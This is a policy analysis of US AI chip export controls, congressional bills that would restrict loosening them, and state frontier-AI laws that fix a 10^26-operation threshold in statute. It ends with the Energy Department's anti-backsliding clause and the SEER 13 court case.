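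The claim matters because the five-year limit on penalties has not run out. An exporter that supplied a Malaysian data centre in December 2023, knowing that a Chinese company would use most of it, could face a penalty until December 2028. The exporter could cite the earlier opinions and argue that BIS had misled it. If it discloses the sale, it may get a smaller penalty, but it would also give BIS evidence about conduct that may have been lawful.

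### Sending 2,000 chips to Poland

An American exporter sells 2,000 H100s to a Polish company for a new data centre in Poland. The shipment comes to 2,000 × 15,832 = 31.7 million TPP. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the date and, since November 2026, on the data centre's customers.

| Rules that apply | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Diffusion Rule as written, from 15 May 2025 | Yes, and BIS would normally grant it | The shipment exceeds the 26.9 million TPP limit for small orders and uses about 4% of Poland's quota |
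| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | On paper, but BIS does not enforce it | The text still covers Poland |
| The November 2026 rule, if all the customers are European companies with no restricted parent | No | Poland is not on the list of controlled destinations |
| The November 2026 rule, if a Chinese company will rent 800 of the chips | Yes, with case-by-case review | 800 × 15,832 is about 12.7 million TPP |

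The Diffusion Rule's small-order limit applied to each calendar year (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The exporter could therefore have avoided the licence by sending 1,699 chips in December and the other 301 in January.

The non-enforcement policy did not cover sales to Chinese companies. BIS later clarified that the older licence requirement for these sales still applied worldwide, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. If the buyer in Poland had been a Chinese company's subsidiary, the exporter would have needed a licence throughout.

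Today, an exporter that doesn't need a licence must still find out how the Polish company checks its customers and warn the company that a later change of use could require BIS's permission. If the Polish company starts with European customers and rents 800 chips to a Chinese one a year later, it has to apply for the licence itself.

A smaller project might need a licence too. If the data centre had 1,000 chips and a Chinese company rented 600 of them, the total would be 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold. But the Chinese company would be using 60% of the computing power, so the exporter would still need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control.

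Since November 2026, however, an exporter sending the same 2,000 chips to a Malaysian company has needed a licence, even if no Chinese company will ever use them. The Diffusion Rule treated Malaysia and Poland alike, and BIS stopped enforcing its quotas for both in May 2025. The repeal mainly brought the Code into line with what BIS was already doing for a Polish data centre with only European customers. For Malaysia, BIS replaced a licence requirement it had ignored for 18 months with one it intends to enforce. It made both changes in the same document, without a vote in Congress.

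## Bills in Congress to stop chip controls being loosened

The November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for sending advanced chips to China. In January 2026, BIS had made some of those licences easier to get, without changing which chips needed one. Members of both parties had begun writing bills in 2025, as the administration changed its mind about chip sales, and the January rule gave them a specific policy to target. Only some of these bills would create a statutory floor, a minimum level of regulation that the executive may not go below. The others would add conditions, require notice to Congress or create new powers.

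### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions.

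Every chip that needed a licence before the rule still needed one afterwards, and the main licensing threshold stayed at a TPP of 4,800. But the rule made approval more likely, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The conditions require the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and they limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company's operations outside China, so on paper Alibaba now has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

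BIS relied on the export act's exemption from notice and comment, so the rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published. The rule was the latest of several changes in the administration's position. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. In December it said it would also allow sales of the H200, with the Treasury collecting a 25% tariff.

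Khawam, a lawyer who used to work at the State Department, reports that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. According to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), licensing records released by a House committee chairman show that Commerce approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. RadarOnline is a tabloid, and approval does not prove that the chips were delivered. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

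A law that only froze the list of controlled chips would not have prevented the January rule. To stop a similar change, Congress has to set in law how export license applications are decided, as well as the threshold above which a license is required.

### The SAFE Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would stop chip controls being loosened by requiring the Commerce Department to deny every application to send advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies based there. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it on 4 December 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

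A chip counts as advanced if it is on BIS's existing control list or reaches any of several thresholds in the bill, such as a TPP of 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second. The bill includes these thresholds so that a chip that reaches one would still be covered if BIS removed it from the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 would be the strongest chips the two companies could sell to China.

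The bill's duty to refuse has no end date, although the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), describes a refusal lasting at least 30 months. The 30 months apply only to the figures that define an "advanced" chip. After that, Commerce could change the figures by publishing a notice, if a majority of the End-User Review Committee agreed and Commerce briefed two congressional committees 30 days ahead. The review committee's members come from executive departments, so they answer to the President. A later administration could therefore keep the duty to refuse but raise the figures until the H200 no longer counted as "advanced", though it would presumably also have to take the chip off the control list.

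The bill has no waiver, so for the first 30 months neither the President nor Commerce could make an exception. It appears to have stalled in the Senate Banking Committee. BillTrack50 lists ten sponsors and shows no action after the referral on the day Ricketts introduced it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a different kind of bill two weeks later, as the administration moved to approve H200 sales. He modeled it on the law on arms sales, which requires the executive to notify Congress before approving a major sale. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have given Congress 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a chip sale to China or another country of concern, but it would not have permanently banned any chip.

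The committee approved a stricter version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. This version added a group of chips for which Commerce must refuse every licence. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Elizabeth Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced with four colleagues on 30 April, includes the same group. The group covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and any that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has a TPP of 4,800 or more.

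| Chip | January 2026 rule | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Case-by-case review | Refused | Possible after notice to Congress |
| A chip with a TPP of 5,000, first sold in 2027 | Normally refused, because it was not on sale when BIS issued the rule | Refused | Refused |
| Nvidia B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 | Normally refused | Refused | Refused |

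Commerce could license the H200 but not a much weaker chip from 2027, because the drafters wanted to stop companies from designing new products to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

For the H200 and similar chips, Commerce would have to send each application to two congressional committees 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer, and could not approve a whole class of sales with one general licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly. A large Chinese technology company would find that standard hard to meet, and the Defense Department already identifies Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. But the officials who sign the certificate work for the President. Because the bill would become part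 of the Export Control Reform Act, the act's exemption from court review would presumably protect a weak certificate from challenge.

Notifying Congress of arms sales has not been enough to stop them. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions introduced to block sales, none of which ultimately succeeded, because a president who wants a sale can veto the resolution. Chip sales would be at least as hard to block. Mast's first draft gave a resolution a fast track through the Senate, but the version he filed in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omits the fast track. The Senate bill has no resolution clause, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to block a sale.

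Most of Congress's influence over arms sales is informal. The State Department shows committees a planned sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally waits if a senior member objects. This works only while both sides want it to. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite an objection, which Congress had no way to enforce. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the bill.

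The duty to refuse licences for the strongest chips is therefore the bill's effective minimum restriction, with no waiver, even for emergencies, and no end date. Commerce could change the figures, as under the SAFE Chips Act, but not until 24 months after the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy, 30 days of consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

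The bill would also cancel existing licences and make Commerce refuse new ones, even for the H200, until 14 days after it submitted the strategy. The strategy has no deadline, but an administration that wanted to sell chips would have a strong reason to write it quickly, because delay would keep the strictest rules in force.

### Conditions and powers without a ceiling

Banks and Warren had tried a milder approach in 2025, in a bill they sponsored with two Republicans and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would give American buyers first refusal on chips meant for China and other countries of concern. A seller would have to advertise the chips to Americans for at least 15 business days, certify that it had no backlog of American orders, and offer foreign buyers no better terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse any export license application without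 that certificate, and the bill has no waiver.

GAIN AI would fix which chips need a licence, starting at a TPP of 4,800, but not which licences Commerce must refuse. Commerce could approve a chip of any power if the exporter provided the certificate. After 36 months Commerce could add technical criteria, following public comment, but the bill gives it no power to relax the existing ones. The January rule would have remained almost intact under the bill, since BIS had already made exporters certify that American orders would not suffer.

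The Senate passed GAIN AI as part of its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would extend BIS's powers to remote access, would protect even less against loosening. FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorses the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to close the rental loophole. The bill would also remove much of the doubt about BIS's legal authority for the November rule.

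But the bill contains no threshold and does not require anyone to set one. "Remote access" counts under the bill only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A later secretary could decide that it does not, which would leave nothing to control. Commerce would have to keep two committees informed of planned regulations, but the bill expressly allows it to act without their approval.

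The Remote Access Security Act was the easiest of the bills to support because it takes nothing away from the executive. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, brought it to the floor on 12 January 2026, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

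### The case against the bills

David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. He reasoned that selling the chips gives Washington leverage, and that China would have a reason to build its own if the United States refused. A law requiring officials to refuse export licences would take that leverage away, because they could no longer offer them to Beijing.

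Mast argues that the buyers are the problem. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" that help to spy on the United States. In an earlier committee statement, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called AI chips strategic technologies, "not ordinary exports".

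How much leverage the bills would take away depends on the chip. OVERWATCH would still let the US bargain with the H200, though under tighter conditions, whereas SAFE Chips would not. The leverage may also be smaller than Sacks thought. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and to pause orders for the H200, which some analysts read as a negotiating tactic and others as protection for Chinese chipmakers.

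Nvidia objects on commercial grounds. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed OVERWATCH and had called GAIN AI "detrimental" to the United States. Opponents fear that lost sales will become permanent. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

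The satellite case is reasonable evidence that a strict export law can harm an industry. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because Huawei made those gains in the months after BIS had loosened the rules for the H200, and Beijing was steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Huawei might have grown as fast whatever Washington did.

Khawam objects to the outright ban in OVERWATCH on drafting grounds. It would write today's view of the threat into a statute, and because laws are so hard to repeal, the ban could outlast the reasons for it. He sees a strong argument for applying notice and review to the most powerful chips as well, with informal objections by committees but no emergency waiver. He argues that the arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it prescribes a process rather than an outcome.

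That alternative needs a cooperative executive, as Khawam acknowledges, and the sponsors had little reason to expect one. As a compromise, they included a delayed power to change the figures, so that they can be updated as chips improve. For at least two years, though, a chip with a TPP of 21,000 would count as top of the range under OVERWATCH, however far the industry had moved on.

Some opponents also claim that the bills intrude on the President's authority over foreign affairs. When a social media post described OVERWATCH as an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." This is the weakest of the objections. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control most exports only because Congress delegated that power to them. Congress has reversed an executive decision to relax controls before, in the 1998 satellite law. A joint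 resolution of the kind Mast proposed also goes to the President for signature, unlike the legislative vetoes that the Supreme Court has struck down.

### The defence bill and the end of the Congress

Few of these bills could pass alone, so their sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The full House had passed its version by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Mast had filed OVERWATCH as an amendment, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

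The Senate's version of the defense bill included OVERWATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also included the Chip Security Act, which would track chips to stop smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The White House added text to OVERWATCH on Chinese use of overseas data centres, but Trump had not endorsed any of the three bills.

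The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed then gave the sponsors momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to put all three into the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made minimal changes and expected to publish the text within days. Both houses still had to pass it, and Trump could veto it.

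Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses. That would include SAFE Chips, GAIN AI and the separate Remote Access Security Act, which received 369 votes. OVERWATCH now addresses some of the same remote access issues, but it would also have to be reintroduced if the defence bill failed. It would probably find support, since the Democrats won the November elections and Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, backs the chip provisions in the Senate's version of the defence bill.

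The final wording will determine which president can loosen the limits. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-generation chips, including the B200, to China. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and an 18-month ban began that day, it would end in mid-2028, leaving his own officials more than six months to raise the figures. Under the Senate bill of April, the 24 months would begin only when the administration submitted its strategy. If it did so on or after 20 January 2027, the figures would stay fixed for the rest of Trump's term, leaving any change to his successor.

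## Laws and bills that write the number into the statute

California, New York and Illinois have already written the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's 2023 order into their statutes on AI models, as some of the chip bills would do with thresholds for exports. A governor who wants a looser threshold therefore needs the state legislature to pass a bill.

The simplest way to protect a threshold is for the legislature to write the number into the statute and give nobody else the power to change it. The drawback is that tightening or updating the number also takes a new law. California's legislature first tried a compromise between a fixed number and an adjustable one.

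### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If a developer fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and that developer was responsible for it.

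From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year by regulation. Inside Global Tech compares this to the Commerce Department's discretion under Biden's order. The agency would have had less freedom, because its figures had to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, and a new Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

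The board would have been only a minor obstacle to a new governor. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members and could have dismissed them at any time, although the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements. The bill also set no maximum for the compute threshold. A court might have rejected an absurdly high figure, but an agency could have defended 10²⁷ as keeping up with the technology.

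The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could not change the dollar amounts. That restriction mainly protected developers. Since a model had to meet both the compute and dollar thresholds, the agency could exempt expensive models by raising the compute figure, but lowering it would not cover models that fell below the dollar amount.

The cost condition would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an average price of $2 an hour, a run just over that size would cost about $140 million and the bill would cover the model, but if the price fell to $1.40, the run would cost about $98 million and the model would be exempt. The legislature would have had to lower the $100 million figure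 to prevent this, but the bill raised it each year with inflation.

### SB 53 and the power that legislators removed

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group whose draft report Arnold and Bernardo commented on. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, follows the group's recommendations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

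Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

No agency can change either figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments for the first report until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

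The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the California act. A looser federal threshold could therefore affect the department's advice, but California's threshold would not change unless the legislature voted to change it.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of this power among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Opponents presumably feared that an Attorney General would extend the law to more companies. But the removal also meant that an Attorney General sympathetic to them could not exempt companies.

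### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version she signed combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation if their computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

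In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the bill's definitions with California's, so the act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

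Unlike California, New York gave an agency a general power to make rules. The amendment printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting requirements.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, but the statute's text does not mention changing the definitions. A rule that replaced 10²⁶ with 10²⁷ would contradict the statute, and a court would very probably strike it down. The office has more discretion on questions the statute leaves open, such as how to count the operations a developer uses to produce synthetic training data. A lenient count could exempt a model near the threshold from the law. From 2028, the office must report annually and recommend any updates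 to the act.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds. Its main provisions give no agency a general power to make rules. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any updates, but its first report is not due until January 2029. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

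### Who can change each threshold

In this table, "the legislature" means both houses plus the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can raise it? | Who can lower it? | What applies if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed): compute | 10²⁶ operations | The agency from 2027, with the board's approval, or the legislature | The same | 10²⁶ |
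| California SB 1047 (vetoed): cost | $100 million | The legislature | The legislature | $100 million, adjusted for inflation |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature | The legislature | Both figures stay |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two figures | The legislature | The legislature | Both figures stay |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two figures | The legislature | The legislature | Both figures stay |

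In every row, the same people can raise and lower the threshold. Some environmental and energy laws let an agency tighten a standard but not loosen it, and none of these texts has such a rule.

The three enacted laws also reinforce each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷, a developer with a model at 5 × 10²⁶ would still have to comply in New York and Illinois, so it would save little unless those legislatures raised theirs too.

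### How a fixed number ages

The laws are likely to cover many more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count models, so one developer could account for many of them.

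By then "frontier model" could be a misleading name. If the largest training run of 2026 takes 10²⁷ operations and the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler found, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2.6 × 10²⁹ operations. A model could then meet the legal definition of "frontier" with less than a two-thousandth of that.

The drafters addressed the growing number of covered models with a revenue threshold. In 2030 a start-up below that threshold with a model just above 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other details. It would not need a risk framework or, in Illinois, an audit. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. These burdens are modest, so the growing number of covered models is not a strong reason to let an agency set the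 threshold.

It is harder to solve the opposite problem, that a dangerous model can fall below the threshold as training methods improve. Suppose a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10²⁶ operations can give expert help with biological weapons, and better methods halve the computation needed each year. In 2028 a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations. The law would not cover it, because a frontier model has to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

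A large company could release a model at or below 10²⁶ without including it in its risk framework, even though the law covers the company's bigger models. A developer whose models all stay at or below that threshold has no duties under these laws.

California's legislators acknowledged this risk in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies before then. This approach depends on the legislature noticing the danger and passing a bill in time. The annual recommendations should help legislators notice it, but Illinois does not require its first report until 2029, which is late for a technology that changes this fast.

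New York had a partial solution but removed it when it amended the RAISE Act. The version Hochul signed in December covered a distilled model even if its own training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The amended definition does not mention distillation, so if a small model is trained on the output of a large one, probably only the operations used in the small model's own training count.

All three laws count fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model" towards the fixed number. But if a company fine-tunes someone else's model, it is unclear whether the operations in the original training run also count towards the company's total.

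Lawfare points out that if the original training operations count, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for customer service. If they don't, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could fine-tune open models and deploy near-frontier models with little oversight. Lawfare argues that California's Department of Technology should update the definition to settle this, but under the statute the department can only recommend an update. Until the legislature acts, the state's lawyers and eventually the courts will have to decide what the text means.

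### Amendment and enforcement

A legislature can change its own number, and New York's did so before its law took effect. The amendment loosened the rules for some developers and tightened them for others. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that spends $150 million on computing for a model above 10²⁶ operations would have had the full set of duties under the December version, but now has only the lighter ones. The December version would have left out a company with $2 billion in revenue whose model cost $90 million to train, because of the cost condition, but the amended version covers that company in full.

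A governor can also influence a statutory threshold without any delegated power. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, which gave legislators a reason to accept her changes. She had much less leverage once the amended law was in place, because she would have needed their votes to change it again.

Enforcement is less secure, because it depends on officials who can change with an election. In Illinois only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties, and neither Illinois nor New York lets private citizens sue for violations. An Attorney General who dislikes the law could decline to bring cases while the 10²⁶ figure stays in the statute, much as Commerce declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

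Even a determined Attorney General can seek only modest penalties. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million, and much less for the largest developers. The bad publicity would probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

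In New York and Illinois, these penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a model above 10²⁶ operations must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty sections list no fine for failing to do so. The revenue threshold therefore matters more than the compute threshold to anyone deciding whether to comply. A legislature could weaken the law without attracting attention by raising the $500 million revenue threshold and leaving the compute threshold at 10²⁶.

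The laws contain some protection against neglect. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so a governor can't easily claim there is no money to administer it. Large developers must publish their frameworks, which lets journalists and researchers check whether a company has one. Incident reports are harder to follow up because all three states exempt them from public records requests and publish only anonymised summaries.

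State officials in California and New York may also let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and officials must withdraw their approval if it no longer is. Illinois goes further by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

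This could bring a federal executive document back into a system that otherwise depends on statutes. If Illinois officials interpreted "equivalent" broadly, a developer could follow federal guidance, which a later president can rewrite, instead of meeting its duties under state law. The 10²⁶ threshold would stay in the statute but matter less to that developer.

### Federal preemption

The largest risk to the state thresholds is federal preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. SB 1047 included a clause yielding to federal law, but a state statute without one is equally subject to preemption. A single act of Congress could remove the threshold in all three states, even for developers that no federal rule covers.

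As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a law overriding the three statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has continued to push for federal legislation to replace state rules, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) describes New York's law as a counterweight to the administration's National Policy Framework for AI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours while California allows 15 days, which helps explain the administration's case.

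The effect of federal preemption on the threshold would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress wrote 10²⁶ into a federal statute, the number would be better protected than it is now, because no state could weaken it and no president could change it alone. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would move in that direction. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would use the 10²⁶ figure to decide which developers must take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and let a federal agency define which models count, the next administration could loosen the threshold for the whole country with one regulation.

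## Clauses that forbid weakening a standard

A legislature that fixes a number in a statute has to pass a new law whenever the number needs updating. If it lets an agency adjust the number instead, a new administration can loosen it. As a compromise, the legislature can include an anti-backsliding clause, which lets the agency tighten the number but never loosen it, or it can require the agency to get legislative approval before loosening it.

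No AI threshold in American law appears to have an anti-backsliding clause, which forbids weakening a standard. The closest precedent is Congress's clause for household appliances, in force since 1987.

### The air-conditioner standard of 2001

In 1978 Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for appliances. In 1983 the department decided that none of nine priority products needed one, and an appeals court found that decision unsupported. In 1987, after appliance makers reached a compromise with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Congress wrote the first standards into the law itself and added a clause that forbids weakening a standard. The Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) recounts this history and is the main ruling on that clause.

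The clause, now section 6295(o)(1) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, provides that the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that raises a covered product's maximum energy use or lowers its minimum efficiency. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) quotes it in full.

The standard for central air conditioners is a minimum seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), which is the cooling delivered over a season, in British thermal units (BTU), divided by the electricity used, in watt-hours. A home that needs 30 million BTU of cooling uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours at SEER 10, 2,500 at SEER 12 and about 2,310 at SEER 13. Congress set the minimum at 10 for the split systems found in many homes. It told the department to decide by January 1994 whether to raise that minimum, and to consider the matter again by January 2001.

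The Department of Energy was seven years late with the first decision. The Clinton administration developed a stricter air conditioner standard, as ENR's *Federal Court Overturns DOE Air Conditioner Standard* reports, but it appeared in the *Federal Register* two days after George W. Bush took office.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2001 | The department published a minimum of SEER 13, binding on manufacturers from 23 January 2006 |
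| 2 February 2001 | It postponed the rule's formal effective date from 21 February to 23 April |
| 20 April 2001 | It suspended the effective date indefinitely |
| 23 May 2002 | It withdrew SEER 13 and adopted SEER 12 |
| 13 January 2004 | The Second Circuit held the replacement invalid |

The manufacturers' trade association had asked for SEER 12. NRDC, two consumer groups and ten states sued to keep SEER 13.

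The department's SEER 12 was still stricter than the SEER 10 that Congress had set in the statute, and no manufacturer had to meet SEER 13 yet. The case therefore depended on when the department's own number became a standard that it could no longer lower.

### When the clause takes hold

The department argued that the clause applied only after a rule had formally changed the Code of Federal Regulations and the department had finished any reconsideration requested on time. It believed that suspending the effective date had kept it free to choose a weaker standard.

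The court held that the clause applies as soon as the department publishes a final standard in the *Federal Register*. The statute sets the department's deadlines by date of publication, treats publication as the last step in making a standard, and counts the manufacturers' time to comply from that date. It does not mention the date the Code changes.

The judges also rejected the idea that the clause took effect only when manufacturers had to comply. Under the statute's timetable, one heat-pump standard was due in 1994 and would bind manufacturers from 2002, but the department had to review it by 2001. If the clause had taken effect in 2002, the department could have used that review to scrap a standard it had published seven years earlier.

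The court was most troubled that the department would control both events that triggered a limit on its own power. It could publish a strict standard on time, suspend it, and replace it with a weaker one whenever it liked. The court also found that the department had no inherent power to reconsider a final rule. A manufacturer that thought a standard too strict could challenge it in an appeals court within 60 days.

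The department would have lost even on its own reading of the clause. It had postponed the effective date without asking for public comment, and the court refused to accept "an emergency of DOE's own making" as good cause for not doing so. The postponement was therefore invalid, and the clause applied once the original date of 21 February 2001 had passed.

The court found the department's withdrawal of SEER 13 unlawful, as the department acknowledged in the Federal Register (2004). Neither the department nor the manufacturers appealed, so the standard was to take effect in January 2006 as planned, according to BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004).

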